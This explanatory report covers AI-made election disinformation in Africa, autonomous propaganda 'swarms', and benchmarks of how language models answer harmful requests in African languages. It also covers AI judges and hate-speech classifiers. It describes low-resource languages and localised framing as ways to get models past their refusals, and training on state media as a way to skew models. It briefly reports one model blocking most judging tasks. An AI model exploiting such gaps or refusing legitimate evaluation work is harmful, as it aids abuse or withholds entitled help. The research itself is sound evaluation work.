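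Descriptions of the complaints suggest that older methods were still common. In August the recurring themes included claims of collusion between parties, fraudulent job adverts for election staff and unverified accusations of corruption, according to *Electoral stakeholders target online disinformation ahead of local government elections* by Moxii Africa, a media-monitoring group. All of these can be plain text. During the vote, people posted real videos of election officials with claims that something improper was happening. An article by Moxii Africa's William Bird, headlined "The video is real, the story is not", is among those listed beside *IEC emerges as major disinformation target as vote counting continues*.

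International counts don't help much either. *Surge in election-related deepfakes* (Gibson, 2026) reports that Surfshark, which sells online privacy software, found news reports of 235 election deepfakes in 46 countries, 87 of them in the United States. The other 45 countries averaged about three each. The count includes only fakes that journalists noticed and wrote about, so one in Hausa that spread only on WhatsApp would probably be missing. It also doesn't measure how many ordinary falsehoods circulated at the same time.

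To measure AI's share of fabrications properly, a monitor would have to sample debunked claims and record how each one was made, with a category for "can't tell". Even then, the sample would cover only claims that fact-checkers had chosen to investigate.

### Propaganda about the Red Sea

Ethiopia lost its coastline when Eritrea became independent in 1993, and its government is campaigning for access to the sea. Schroeder and colleagues report that AI-generated images, videos, voices and music supporting that campaign have circulated on X and TikTok. Former officials and pro-government accounts helped spread some of it. This material promotes a foreign-policy goal rather than a candidate, but a governing party could use the same tools in an election.

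Fact-checkers have difficulty countering a stirring song or a picture of national triumph, because neither has to make a factual claim. They could check the claim, made in Amharic posts on Facebook, that Ethiopian troops had seized the Eritrean port of Assab. The pictures were digitally manipulated, though nobody has shown that AI was involved. Okong'o, who described the case for Poynter, writes that the posts spread widely and undermined efforts to calm tensions between the countries. That is a plausible judgement by someone who knows the region, but not a measurement. The Assab posts were the more dangerous of the two examples, even without established AI use, because a false report of an invasion could provoke a real response.

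### Has AI made much difference so far?

A sceptic can argue that AI has added little because falsehoods were already easy to make. Putting a false caption on an old video of violence takes a minute and costs nothing. On this view, the difficult part is spreading falsehoods, which takes people with large followings or access to the right WhatsApp groups, and AI doesn't supply those by itself. During Uganda's 2021 election, before the current generation of AI tools, accounts linked to the government ran a coordinated campaign on Facebook. The authorities blocked Facebook after it suspended the accounts, and a government with that much power has less need of deepfakes.

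The opposing argument is that fakes are quickly getting cheaper to make. Tom Gshlain, who monitors social media for South Africa's Centre for Analytics and Behavioural Change, says that making anyone appear to say anything can cost less than a mobile data bundle. *AI exacerbates election disinformation, say experts* (Mzekandaba, 2026) reports that a phone and a short recording are enough, and that most of the tools are free to try. Bloomwit Africa's *Nigeria's First 'Deepfake Election'* (2026) adds that detecting and correcting a fake has not become any cheaper. Bloomwit is a public relations firm that advises clients on such risks, so it has a reason to make them sound urgent, but the Ramaphosa image shows the same imbalance. It may have taken a minute to generate, while Africa Check had to trace its origin, watch a video and compare two clips.

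The record so far fits the sceptic's case better. There is no good evidence that any incident described here changed an election, and several of the falsehoods that seemed most effective were ordinary edits. But the argument that fakes were never difficult to produce is much weaker for audio. Faking a candidate's voice used to take a skilled impersonator or a lot of splicing, and now takes only a short sample of the voice. Audio also spreads easily on WhatsApp and local radio, where listeners have no picture to examine. If cloned voices become convincing in Hausa or Luo, they will probably appear there first, and fact-checkers will have trouble finding them.

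Doubt is harder to measure than the number of fakes. The share of South Africans who felt confident about recognising fake news fell from 62% in 2023 to 52% in 2025/26, and only 18% said they regularly check election information before sharing it, according to allAfrica's *SA Local Elections Will Test Voters' Ability to Spot Fake News* (2026). Lower confidence may be healthy if people used to overrate their ability, but it becomes harmful if they start dismissing real recordings too or believing whichever side they already support.

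### Automated campaigns

The most ambitious fear is that AI systems will run whole propaganda campaigns by themselves. Schroeder and colleagues examine this possibility for Mali and Ethiopia in their October 2026 paper. They define a malicious AI swarm as several AI agents, meaning programs that can act with some independence, that keep up lasting identities, share information, adapt to how people react and work together to influence opinion. Thousands of AI-written posts do not amount to a swarm, and neither do fake accounts that repeat one message on a schedule. The paper distinguishes four levels:

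| Level | What the AI does | What people do |
|---|---|---|
| AI-assisted content | Writes, translates and varies messages | Run the campaign |
| Coordinated fake personas | Supports many accounts with different identities | Direct most of their activity |
| Adaptive campaign | Changes messages and targets as users react | Supervise less closely |
| Goal-revising swarm | Also changes its own intermediate goals and reassigns tasks | Give little direction |

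The researchers found no clear evidence that fully autonomous swarms are operating at scale anywhere. The Red Sea material belongs to the first level. The researchers also cite a 2024 report on a pro-government network on X in Rwanda that used AI. That network probably belongs to the first or second level.

They expect campaigns that combine people and AI to appear before fully autonomous ones. Software drafts fifty versions of a message, and a human who knows the local politics chooses the best ones and gives them to real influencers to post. Ethiopia already has the people for this in the government's "media army" and its supporters abroad. Mali has more competing groups, including the state, armed movements and foreign governments, so no single organisation controls the messages.

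One experiment suggests that AI can help such campaigns. When a state-backed operation began using AI, it published more articles, and survey participants found them no less credible than its earlier ones. In separate tests, small open-weight models running on ordinary computers wrote short political messages in the voice of an invented person. Anyone can download these models, and a company can't withdraw access to a model once someone has downloaded it. But nobody has tested them in a real coordinated campaign, and publishing more articles doesn't mean that more people read them.

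Small online communities may be easier to mislead. One snapshot of Twitter identified 56,505 Malian accounts. Adding 5,000 convincing fakes would mean one for about every 11 real accounts, enough to make a fringe opinion look popular. Journalists and election observers who use social media to judge public opinion could also be fooled.

### Does a shortage of language data protect people?

If AI writes poor Tigrinya, Schroeder and colleagues doubt that this makes Tigrinya speakers safer from AI propaganda overall, because the same shortage of data also weakens the software meant to detect it. They accept that it offers some protection, since grammatical text is not necessarily persuasive and cultural mistakes can give a fake persona away.

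Producing propaganda in a poorly supported language is easier than moderating it. If only one in ten AI-written Tigrinya messages sounds natural, a propagandist who speaks the language can generate 100 and use the ten good ones. A platform cannot choose which posts to moderate, so if its software recognises only one harmful post in ten, the other nine stay up unless somebody reports them. An attacker without a Tigrinya speaker can still use images, mix languages or write in a regional language that the model handles better, and English is often enough for messages about Nigerian politics.

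AI's poor command of some African languages may still protect their speakers from automated conversation. If an operator used AI to argue with strangers all day in Afan Oromo and nine in ten replies were unusable, a person would have to check each one. Such campaigns will therefore probably still need people, which makes them more expensive. This protection will shrink as models improve, and it was never much use against a government that can pay plenty of native speakers.

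A shortage of text could also make AI models easier to influence. Schroeder and colleagues describe research that found Chinese state-coordinated media in language models' training data. Further training on such material made open-weight models more favourable to China's institutions and leaders. Nobody appears to have shown the same effect for an African government. But if a language has little online text and the state controls much of its press, official material could make up a large share of a model's training data, with less independent writing to balance it.

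For now, limited internet access protects people from AI-made fabrications better than limited data does. The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a UN agency, estimated that 36% of people in its Africa region used the internet in 2025, compared with 74% worldwide, so most people there can't see an AI-made post directly. But those who are online include many of the journalists, teachers, officials and religious leaders whom others rely on for news, and people who hear a claim from them can't check the picture for signs of AI generation, such as malformed hands.

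Some defences do not depend on understanding the language. Platforms can look for accounts that post at the same times, share technical traces or push the same story. AI makes this harder by varying the wording and timing, and real volunteers who follow a government's instructions can look much like a network of fake accounts. Making users prove that they are real people would stop more fake accounts, but it could expose activists who criticise their government anonymously. Schroeder and colleagues suggest letting verified people post under pseudonyms, with strong legal protection against unmasking them. Critics would have good reason to doubt that protection in a country where the government runs the propaganda.

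## How AI assistants answer harmful requests in African languages

Developers do most of their safety training in English, so an AI assistant may be less likely to refuse a request for hateful messages in Hausa. It may also write such poor Hausa that the messages are useless. Tests published in 2026 found both problems, and the poor writing often hides the failure to refuse.

The tests most relevant to everyday use are those in which the user asks for something harmful without trying to trick the model.

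### Refused, fulfilled or misunderstood

*TukaBench* (Akinode, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 models in English and seven African languages: Amharic, Chichewa, Hausa, Igbo, isiXhosa, Swahili and Yoruba. It used three sets of harmful requests. The first was a translation of 100 requests from JailbreakBench, a standard English test. For the second, native speakers rewrote those 100 requests to include African places and institutions. The third had 343 new requests, which people in Nigeria wrote and translators adapted for other countries. More than half of these 343 concern physical harm or fraud, such as mob justice and mobile-money scams.

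GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, labeled each answer as harmful compliance if it provided what the user wanted, as a refusal if it explicitly declined, and as deflection if it did neither. The table shows how the rates changed from English to the average of six African languages. It leaves out isiXhosa, for which some results were missing.

| Model | Harmful compliance | Refusal | Deflection |
|---|---|---|---|
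| Average of all 16 | 15.8% → 17.2% | 78.1% → 62.7% | 6.1% → 20.1% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 (Anthropic) | 13.9% → 32.6% | 81.0% → 43.4% | 5.0% → 24.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 (Anthropic) | 10.9% → 7.5% | 80.7% → 79.9% | 8.4% → 12.6% |
| GPT-4o (OpenAI) | 16.5% → 23.5% | 79.0% → 60.7% | 4.5% → 15.8% |
| GPT-5.2 (OpenAI) | 5.8% → 9.3% | 90.7% → 83.1% | 3.5% → 7.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) | 2.1% → 2.4% | 76.0% → 53.6% | 21.9% → 44.0% |
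| DeepSeek 3.2 (DeepSeek) | 11.4% → 18.5% | 83.0% → 61.1% | 5.6% → 20.4% |

On average, the models complied with harmful requests barely more often in African languages than in English. They refused about 15 percentage points less often, and deflections accounted for almost all of that difference. A model that deflects has not refused the request, and it may start to comply if it learns the language better. A test that labelled answers only as harmful or harmless would miss this risk, because the models would look nearly as safe in African languages as in English.

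This happened to some extent with xAI's assistant, Grok. Grok 3 deflected 50% of the Nigerian-written requests in Amharic and complied with 13%. Its successor, Grok 4.3, deflected 27% and complied with 18%. The newer model understood more of the requests and refused most of these, raising refusals from 37% to 54%, but it also gave more harmful answers.

A model can deflect a request even when it understands it. Gemini 3.1 Pro deflected 22% of requests in English, which it surely understands. The label also covers evasive and incomplete answers, so a model that gave general facts about fraud when asked for help with a scam would probably count as deflecting. Still, misunderstanding probably explains much of the increase in the African languages, because deflection of harmless requests also rose, from about 13% in English to about 28% in the African languages across eight models.

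Strangely, GPT-5.2 refused 72% of the same harmless requests in English. Some needless refusals are to be expected, because the requests are designed to resemble harmful ones. But the instructions that Akinode and colleagues published for the judge describe every request as harmful. If they used the same instructions here, the judge may have mislabelled some helpful answers.

### English results don't predict the rest

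Haiku, Anthropic's smaller and cheaper model, complied with harmful requests only slightly more often than Opus in English, but more than four times as often in the African languages. It did worst in Yoruba, where it complied with 58% of the translated JailbreakBench requests, compared with 8% in Amharic and 2% in English. A company that chose Haiku to save money after testing it only in English, or only in English and Amharic, would have had no warning of the Yoruba result.

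Opus complied with harmful requests less often in African languages than in English, but this is weak evidence that it was safer in those languages. Its refusal rate barely changed, and deflections rose about as much as harmful answers fell.

Harmful compliance in the African languages fell from 23.5% with GPT-4o to 9.3% with GPT-5.2, and deflection halved. Ordinary progress between generations therefore helped a great deal, though GPT-5.2 still did worse in these languages than in English. Models released since then may well do better again. But Haiku 4.5 did worse than GPT-4o despite being newer, so newer models still need to be tested.

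### Local details

Facebook's advert checks may have missed calls for violence in English because the targets were Kenyan, and AI assistants seem to have a similar weakness with harmful requests set in Africa. In English, GPT-4o complied with 3% of the original JailbreakBench requests but with 23% of the versions rewritten for African settings. The rate rose from 1% to 7% for GPT-5.2 and from 2% to 11% for Opus. A shortage of Hausa or Igbo text can't be the reason, since all these requests were in English.

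In the seven African languages, GPT-5.2 complied with about 3% of the translated requests and 11% of the localised ones. For this model, adding local details made more difference than changing the language. Changing the language mattered more for DeepSeek 3.2, which complied with none of the original English requests, but with 19% of their translations into African languages and 20% of the localised versions.

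However, the localised requests are not exact equivalents of the originals. In one case, a request for a guide to cheating in exams became a question about how schools in Uganda cheat, which a journalist might also ask. Some of the increase may therefore come from questions that are less clearly harmful. The Nigerian-written set excludes requests that GPT-5.2 easily refused, so the model's results on that set probably exaggerate how often it would comply with ordinary harmful requests.

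A developer who only translates an English test is likely to get a reassuring result that doesn't hold for users in Kano or Kampala.

### AfriGuard's paired requests

In *AFRIGUARD*, Azime, Alabi and colleagues built a much larger test in October 2026, with about 2,000 requests in each of ten languages: Amharic, Hausa, Igbo, isiZulu, Oromo, Shona, Swahili, Twi, Wolof and Yoruba. They chose ten categories of harm with advice from two experts on AI governance in Africa. Grok 3 then wrote about 500 English scenarios for each language, set in countries where people speak that language. The researchers used Grok because other models sometimes refused to write about sensitive topics or lacked enough information about recent events.

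Native speakers rated nearly all the scenarios as plausible, except in Senegal, where about 15% of ratings were poor. For each scenario, Grok wrote two harmless and two harmful requests. Google's software translated them, and native speakers corrected the translations. One scenario concerned fake charities for refugees in Goma, in eastern Congo. It included a harmless request for information on how to register a charity there and a harmful request for help with a donation scam. Because of this pairing, a model can't do well by refusing everything that mentions refugees and money.

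All three native speakers agreed on whether a request was safe for 98.8% of the requests, after the teams with lower agreement had rechecked their labels. Agreement was probably this high because Grok was instructed to write harmful requests that were "highly dangerous or illegal", whereas real posts, like those from the Tigray war, are often ambiguous. AfriGuard therefore mainly tests clear cases, written by a model to imitate how Africans would phrase them.

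Azime and colleagues then had an AI judge score the answers of ten models from 0 to 100:

| Model | Safety, African languages | Safety, English | Language quality, African languages | Language quality, English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 96.7 | 98.8 | 86.2 | 99.0 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 82.7 | 87.8 | 69.0 | 93.3 |
| Gemma 4 31B (Google, open-weight) | 68.5 | 87.5 | 46.8 | 73.5 |
| AfriqueQwen3.5 9B (adapted to African languages) | 55.1 | 77.4 | 46.3 | 73.8 |
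| Qwen3.5 4B (Alibaba, open-weight) | 36.0 | 78.0 | 16.4 | 65.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B (Meta, open-weight) | 32.2 | 76.0 | 8.4 | 74.1 |

The number before the "B" is the model's size in billions of parameters, the values it learns in training. Models this small matter because a ministry or start-up could run one cheaply on its own computer.

In giving Llama a safety score of 32.2, the judge marked down needless refusals and "incidental non-assistance" as well as help with harmful requests, so the score does not mean that Llama helped with two-thirds of those requests. The researchers use "incidental non-assistance" for cases where a model avoids causing harm only because its answer is incoherent, incomplete or in the wrong language, which is close to deflection in TukaBench. Counting these cases against the model is reasonable, because a garbled answer is also no help to someone who asks how to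 register a charity.

The judge, GPT-5.6 Sol, and the top scorer, GPT-5.6 Luna, are both OpenAI models. A judge may favour answers that resemble its own, so Luna's 14-point lead over Gemini in African languages may be overstated. Comparing each model's English scores with its own scores in African languages is safer. Luna lost only about 2 points between English and African languages, while Llama lost 44, and favouritism towards OpenAI can't explain a drop that large within Llama's own scores.

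Training a small model, the 4-billion-parameter version of AfriqueQwen, on AfriGuard's requests and model answers raised its safety score in African languages from 50.5 to 73.9, but lowered its score for understanding the local culture from 58.2 to 47.8. A different training format, which also taught the model to name the type of risk, reduced its safety score to 38.5. Developers therefore need to test a model again after such training, because African-language examples may not make it safer.

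### What happens inside the model

A model's answers alone don't show why it refuses harmful requests in English but not in Hausa, so Oppong, Sahil and colleagues (2026) looked for the cause inside small models in *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages*. They built a dataset called LoDNA by translating harmful requests into Amharic, Hausa, Swahili and Twi, and writing a second version of each with local wording.

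Each layer of a model turns a request into a long list of numbers, which defines a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. Harmful English requests tend to fall in a different region of this space from harmless ones. Subtracting the average point for harmless requests from the average for harmful ones gives an arrow from the harmless region to the harmful one. Researchers call this arrow the refusal direction because earlier work linked movement along it to refusals.

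Oppong and colleagues computed the same kind of arrow for each African language and measured how much of the English arrow it reproduced. If *e* is the English arrow and *h* is the arrow for, say, Hausa, then

retained component = 100% × (*h* · *e*) ÷ (*e* · *e*)

The dot means multiplying the matching numbers in the two lists and adding the results. Suppose there were only two dimensions, with *e* = (4, 0) and *h* = (0.2, 3). Then *h* · *e* is 0.8 and *e* · *e* is 16, so the retained component is 5%. In this example, the model clearly separates harmful from harmless requests in Hausa, because *h* is about three-quarters as long as *e*, but it separates them in a direction nearly at right angles to *e*. A value of 100% would mean that Hausa requests moved as far along the English arrow as English ones, and a negative value would mean that they moved the opposite way.

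The table gives the results for the literal translations, measured at the models' 16th layer:

| Model | Amharic | Hausa | Swahili | Twi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral | 2.1% | −0.6% | −7.4% | 3.7% |
| Llama | −7.4% | −1.6% | 27.3% | 5.8% |
| Qwen2.5 | −1.2% | 1.0% | −1.1% | 8.6% |

Only Swahili in Llama exceeded 10%. The larger supply of Swahili text can't fully explain this, because Swahili did badly in the other two models. Local wording changed little in Llama, where the Swahili figure was 27.7%.

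These figures fit the idea that English safety training is not carrying over to the other languages, but they don't prove it. A model could recognise harm in Hausa but represent it in a different place from harm in English. It could also fail to understand the text at all, which is a particular worry in Amharic, where the tokenizer breaks words into many fragments. Mistral clearly understood one harmful Swahili request, because it complied in fluent Swahili.

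The internal measure did not predict behaviour very well either. Oppong and colleagues estimated how likely the models were to begin with a standard refusal, such as "I'm sorry" or its equivalent in the local language. The average probability was about 1%. Hausa had the highest, at 3.6%, despite having some of the weakest overlap with English, while Swahili had only 0.2%.

The researchers did not alter the models' internal states to see whether refusals changed, so the evidence is correlational. All the models had 7 to 8 billion parameters, and their developers had not specifically trained them for safety in African languages. Opus 4.8 refused at almost the same rate in English and in African languages, so some safety behaviour probably carries over across languages in larger models.

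### A perfect refusal rate in Hausa

Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open-weight model, was one of the safest models tested in Hausa by the usual measure, refusal rate. In *Aligning Large Language Models for Safety in African Languages*, Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues (2026) gave it 500 harmful requests in Hausa and recorded a refusal rate of 100%.

The researchers had an AI judge, Google's Gemini, label each answer either "safe" or "unsafe", and they counted every safe answer as a refusal. When asked how to steal from a particular shop, the model described the shop in broken Hausa, and this counted as a refusal even though the model hadn't declined the request. The judge rated 96.2% of the supposed refusals as low quality, meaning incoherent, in the wrong language or irrelevant. The model was about as bad at harmless tasks. When asked about a Hausa food made from millet, it replied mostly in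 Chinese.

Lemofouet and colleagues then trained the model on examples of good answers in Hausa. With 3,000 human-corrected examples, the quality score for its replies to harmful requests rose from 2% to 24%, but it also refused 40.5% of harmless requests, up from 9.6%. Adding 7,000 uncorrected machine translations raised the quality score to 35% and reduced refusals of harmless requests to 24.5%. The refusal rate for harmful requests stayed at 100% throughout, so it did not reflect any of these changes.

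A second stage trained the model to prefer the better of two answers. Needless refusals fell to 11%, and the researchers conclude that this stage taught the model when to refuse. But it seems more likely to have undone most of the first stage, because the quality scores fell back to 2% and 4%, close to the original model's, and the sample answers are incoherent in much the same way.

A keyword test can also mistake refusals for compliance. *LSR* (Faruna, 2026) reported that Gemini 2.5 Flash refused about 90% of harmful requests in English but only 35 to 55% in Yoruba, Hausa, Igbo and Igala, a smaller Nigerian language. The scoring program recognised refusals mainly by English phrases such as "I cannot", so it would usually have counted a clear refusal in Yoruba as compliance. The test also used only 14 requests per language, and the English ones were blunter than the rest. The gap may be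 real, but this test is weak evidence for it.

### Yoruba and Nigerian Pidgin

*Red-Teaming Large Language Models in Low-Resource African Languages* (Anyanwu, Lemofouet and colleagues, 2026) tested six models, all fairly old by now, in Yoruba and Nigerian Pidgin, using 400 openly harmful requests written or adapted for Nigeria. Two native speakers of each language judged a sample of 120 answers from each model in that language, rating whether each answer was harmful and, separately, whether the model had understood the request.

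| Model | Harmful, English | Harmful, Yoruba | Harmful, Pidgin | Understood, Yoruba | Understood, Pidgin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 13% | 6% | 12% | 92% | 98% |
| Qwen3 32B | 13% | 1% | 28% | 8% | 87% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 16% | 31% | 31% | 31% | 68% |
| GPT-4o mini | 18% | 41% | 23% | 72% | 55% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 34% | 11% | 46% | 8% | 50% |
| Aya 101 | 60% | 25% | 48% | 28% | 52% |

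Qwen3 looks safest in Yoruba, but it understood only 8% of the Yoruba requests. It understood most requests in Pidgin, which shares much of its vocabulary with English, and its share of harmful answers there was more than twice as high as in English. Gemini was the only model that understood nearly everything in both Yoruba and Pidgin and seldom gave harmful answers, so a model can understand Yoruba well and still be reasonably safe in it. Training a model on a language doesn't guarantee that it will understand requests in that language. Cohere trained Aya 101 on 101 languages, including Yoruba, yet the model understood only 28% of the Yoruba requests.

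The scores for understanding are flawed. They show GPT-4o mini understanding 72% of the requests in Yoruba but only 50% in English, which is hard to believe. The model refused 47% of the English requests, so the annotators may have counted some short refusals as failures to understand. Such miscounting can't explain Qwen3's low score in Yoruba, because Qwen3 refused only 1% of the Yoruba requests.

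In Pidgin, the models gave harmful answers to 44% of requests for stereotypes or discriminatory content, compared with 27% of requests for dangerous instructions. An assistant can recognise a question about weapons by its subject, but recognising why a generalisation about the Igbo or the Fulani is harmful requires some knowledge of Nigerian society.

### Can an AI judge the answers?

Human scoring is slow, so most of these tests used one AI model to judge another. The judge then has to understand the same languages that the tested models struggle with. To check GPT-4.1, Akinode and colleagues had three native speakers per language label the answers of five models to 50 harmful requests. The last column shows how often GPT-4.1 chose the label that most of the speakers had chosen:

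| Language | Harmful compliance, according to people | Refusal | Deflection | Agreement with GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swahili | 29% | 62% | 9% | 80% |
| Hausa | 48% | 43% | 10% | 70% |
| Chichewa | 42% | 36% | 22% | 66% |
| Yoruba | 34% | 27% | 39% | 61% |
| Igbo | 22% | 27% | 51% | 58% |
| Amharic | 22% | 15% | 63% | 57% |

With three labels to choose from, 57% is better than guessing but far too low to measure small differences. The judge's mistakes could easily have produced the rise in average harmful compliance from 15.8% to 17.2%.

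The judge may also have missed many harmful answers. On average, people found harmful compliance in 33% of the answers from these five models, while GPT-4.1 had found it in 18% across all the requests. The 50 requests may have been harder than the rest, which could explain some of the difference, but the difference in Amharic is too large to dismiss. GPT-4.1 labelled 57% to 97% of GPT-5.2's Amharic answers as refusals, depending on the set of requests, while Amharic speakers labelled only 18% that way.

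The speakers' labels also change which languages look risky. Amharic has the lowest rate of harmful compliance in the table, along with Igbo, but mainly because the models so often missed the point of the request. Excluding deflected answers, 59% of Amharic answers were harmful, compared with 32% of Swahili answers.

Newer AI judges still often disagreed with people. Across the six languages, Gemini 3.5 agreed with people 70% of the time and Claude Opus 5 68%, compared with 65% for GPT-4.1. Both did somewhat better than GPT-4.1 in Amharic but worse in Swahili.

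Part of the disagreement may arise because the human annotators saw the original English request next to the translation, while GPT-4.1 saw only the translation and the answer. If GPT-4.1 misread the Amharic request, it had no English version to check against, so including one would be an easy improvement to try. Some answers are also hard for anyone to classify. All three Amharic speakers chose different labels for 36 of 250 answers, compared with 10 in Swahili. The researchers excluded these answers from the comparison, so the true rate of agreement is, if anything, lower.

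AfriGuard's judge scored higher, but its figures aren't comparable with TukaBench's. Reviewers in Amharic, Swahili and Yoruba accepted 87 to 96% of its labels. TukaBench's annotators chose their own labels independently, whereas AfriGuard's reviewers were shown each label and asked whether they agreed with it, and people tend to accept a plausible answer when they are shown one.

A judge can also mistake fluency for quality. In the Hausa study, one of the trained models answered the question about the millet food with fluent nonsense about an organisation that looks after animals. Gemini rated the answer high quality and helpful, though anyone who knew the food would have seen the mistake.

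When Azime and colleagues tested different models as judges, Claude Fable 5 blocked or failed to complete 71% of the judgements on harmful requests in African languages and 63% of those in English. Gemini 3.8 Flash failed on 36% in African languages but only 5% in English. GPT-5.6 Sol almost never failed, so they used it as the judge, which meant that one OpenAI model judged another.

Small-scale human checks are affordable. Akinode and colleagues paid $0.20 per label, so the 4,500 labels they used to compare people and judges cost about $900.

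## Automated moderation in African languages

Platforms never hired many moderators who read Igbo, Tigrinya or Afan Oromo, and they are now giving more moderation work to software. Meta is moving to AI systems that it says cover the languages of 98% of people online, and in TikTok's latest European figures, software makes more than nine in ten removals. *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (Tonneau, Thurgood et al., 2026) describes a wider trend of companies cutting human review to save money, often in the name of free expression.

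Meta's 98% figure is a share of internet users and does not show which languages are included. The other 2% is more than 100 million people, who could include speakers of many smaller African languages. Chala read the policy pages and transparency reports of Meta, TikTok and X and found no error rates for Ethiopian languages, so the best evidence comes from tests of publicly available software.

### An audit in Amharic and Afan Oromo

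Chala tested three classifiers on 838 public posts from Facebook, X and TikTok, 470 in Amharic and 368 in Afan Oromo. The posts date from 2020 to 2025 and concern events such as the Tigray war, later fighting in the Amhara and Oromia regions, and the assassination of the Oromo singer Hachalu Hundessa. Two people labelled each post as hate, counterspeech (a reply that challenges hate) or neutral. They labelled 597 posts as hate.

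The first classifier was Google's Perspective API, which supports neither language and rejected every post. Chala then gave it English translations made by people. The second was AfroXLMR, a model built for African languages. Chala trained it on Amharic tweets from *AfriHate* (Muhammad, Abdulmumin and colleagues, 2025), a public collection of labelled tweets in 15 African languages. The third, Amharic mBERT, handles only Amharic.

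| Method | Language | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perspective, on English translations | Amharic | 100% | 11% | 20% |
| Perspective, on English translations | Afan Oromo | 100% | 9% | 16% |
| AfroXLMR | Amharic | 91% | 64% | 75% |
| AfroXLMR | Afan Oromo | 94% | 17% | 29% |
| Amharic mBERT | Amharic | 86% | 56% | 68% |
| Flagging every post | Amharic | 70% | 100% | 83% |
| Flagging every post | Afan Oromo | 72% | 100% | 84% |

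The last two rows show what a program would score if it called every post hateful, and are not from the audit. Such a program would beat all three classifiers on F1 because about seven in ten of the posts were hateful, so F1 is a poor guide here and recall is more informative. AfroXLMR, the best of the three classifiers, missed 119 of 331 hateful posts in Amharic and 221 of 266 in Afan Oromo.

Perspective missed about nine in ten hateful posts even though people had translated them. A platform would have to rely on machine translation, which would probably lose more of the meaning. However, Perspective gives each text a score, and the user chooses the cut-off. Since every post it flagged was hateful, a lower cut-off might have caught many more.

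Chala concludes that wrongful flags were comparatively rare, but the share of flags that are wrong depends on how many of the posts are hateful. AfroXLMR wrongly flagged 20 of the 139 Amharic posts that were not hateful, or 14%. If hate were as rare as in the random sample of Nigerian tweets, most of AfroXLMR's flags would be wrong even if it flagged only 1.4% of the posts that were not hateful.

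The test was easier than real moderation in one respect, because Chala left out 113 posts that did not fit a yes-or-no decision about hate; the two labellers agreed almost perfectly on the rest, whereas the experts who labelled posts about the Tigray war often disagreed. But Chala made the test harder by masking explicit slurs, which removed some of the easiest clues and probably lowered recall. Meta's Amharic classifier is private and may do better or worse than any of these.

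### Why Afan Oromo did so badly

AfroXLMR had the same design and settings in both tests, but its hate speech training used only Amharic examples. Amharic uses Ge'ez script, Afan Oromo uses Latin letters, and the two languages are only distantly related, so little of that training would carry over. Chala therefore attributes the drop from 75% to 29% to missing training data rather than anything about Afan Oromo itself.

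Results from Muhammad and colleagues support this explanation. They trained a newer version of AfroXLMR on tweets in all 15 languages, and its F1 for hate speech was 80% in Afan Oromo and 78% in Amharic. Afan Oromo is evidently no harder than Amharic for a model trained on examples of it.

But the same results contradict Chala's statement that AfriHate has no training data for Afan Oromo, since the dataset includes 3,517 training tweets in the language. Chala's model did badly because it was trained only on the Amharic tweets. The audit shows what happens when a company trains a classifier in one language and uses it in another. It does not show that Afan Oromo speakers must go without a classifier. Someone could train a better one on public data, although no one has tested such a model on Chala's posts.

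### Counterspeech and the work left to volunteers

Counterspeech accounted for most of the wrongful flags by both Amharic classifiers (17 of 20 for AfroXLMR and 20 of 29 for Amharic mBERT). Someone who condemns a slur often has to repeat it, so a classifier that has mostly learned which words go with hate can mistake the reply for hate. Tonneau and colleagues found the same kind of mistake in other languages, where software flagged tweets that quoted or mentioned hate.

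Chala's interviews suggest that people adapt to automated moderation. A man called Henok in the study, who runs a fact-checking page on TikTok, said the system seems to detect sensitive words "but not the purpose of the post", and that appeals usually bring a generic answer, if any. Meron, a volunteer fact-checker, sometimes avoids a phrase even when she needs to discuss it. Removal figures can't capture this effect because they don't include the posts she would otherwise have written.

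Of the 20 people interviewed between November 2025 and June 2026, 12 worked mainly as fact-checkers, four as counter-speakers and four as both. Most were unpaid. Senait, who organises a fact-checking campaign, translates platforms' rules into Amharic and Afan Oromo and shows users how to report posts, tasks one might expect the platforms to do themselves. She said she loses time, sleep and sometimes peace of mind to the work. Mulugeta, a journalist living abroad, described paying for such work with other jobs and small grants.

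Companies often say that automation spares people from seeing traumatic material, but Chala argues that when software misses hateful posts, volunteers read them without the counselling or rest breaks an employer could provide. A sample of twenty people found through personal contacts can't show how much work has shifted to volunteers, and Ethiopia had volunteers long before the latest software. Still, Chala's argument is consistent with the audit, since somebody has to find the posts that classifiers miss.

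The volunteers themselves use AI to translate, summarise and write first drafts, then edit the results heavily because readers notice a generic tone and trust it less. Ermias, who runs a Facebook page against misinformation, finds the tools useful for speed but does not trust them "with final meaning".

According to Chala, automated systems at TikTok and Meta failed in April 2026 to flag harassment of an Ethiopian creator who posted in Afan Oromo. They also failed to flag the posts she made before she died by suicide. Those posts stayed on Facebook after TikTok had removed them.

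### Large language models as moderators

A large language model can judge a post without special training, which might help languages that have few labelled examples. To test this, Muhammad and colleagues gave OpenAI's GPT-4o 20 labelled examples in its instructions and compared it with the version of AfroXLMR that they had trained on all 15 languages. Native speakers had labelled the tweets as hateful, abusive or neutral. These are the F1 scores for the hateful ones:

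| Language | Hateful tweets in the dataset | Trained AfroXLMR | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swahili | 3,974 | 88% | 80% |
| Tigrinya | 2,940 | 85% | 64% |
| Afan Oromo | 2,293 | 80% | 73% |
| Amharic | 2,246 | 78% | 68% |
| Nigerian Pidgin | 1,177 | 49% | 57% |
| Somali | 388 | 33% | 45% |
| Hausa | 343 | 73% | 41% |
| Igbo | 251 | 91% | 75% |
| Yoruba | 150 | 12% | 53% |

AfroXLMR, the trained model, did better than GPT-4o in all four languages with more than 2,000 hateful tweets. GPT-4o did far better in Yoruba, where the researchers kept at least 100 of the 150 hateful tweets for testing, leaving AfroXLMR at most 50 to learn from. The number of examples doesn't fully explain the results, because AfroXLMR scored 91% in Igbo with only 251 hateful tweets. That score may be high because a keyword search had found tweets that resembled each other.

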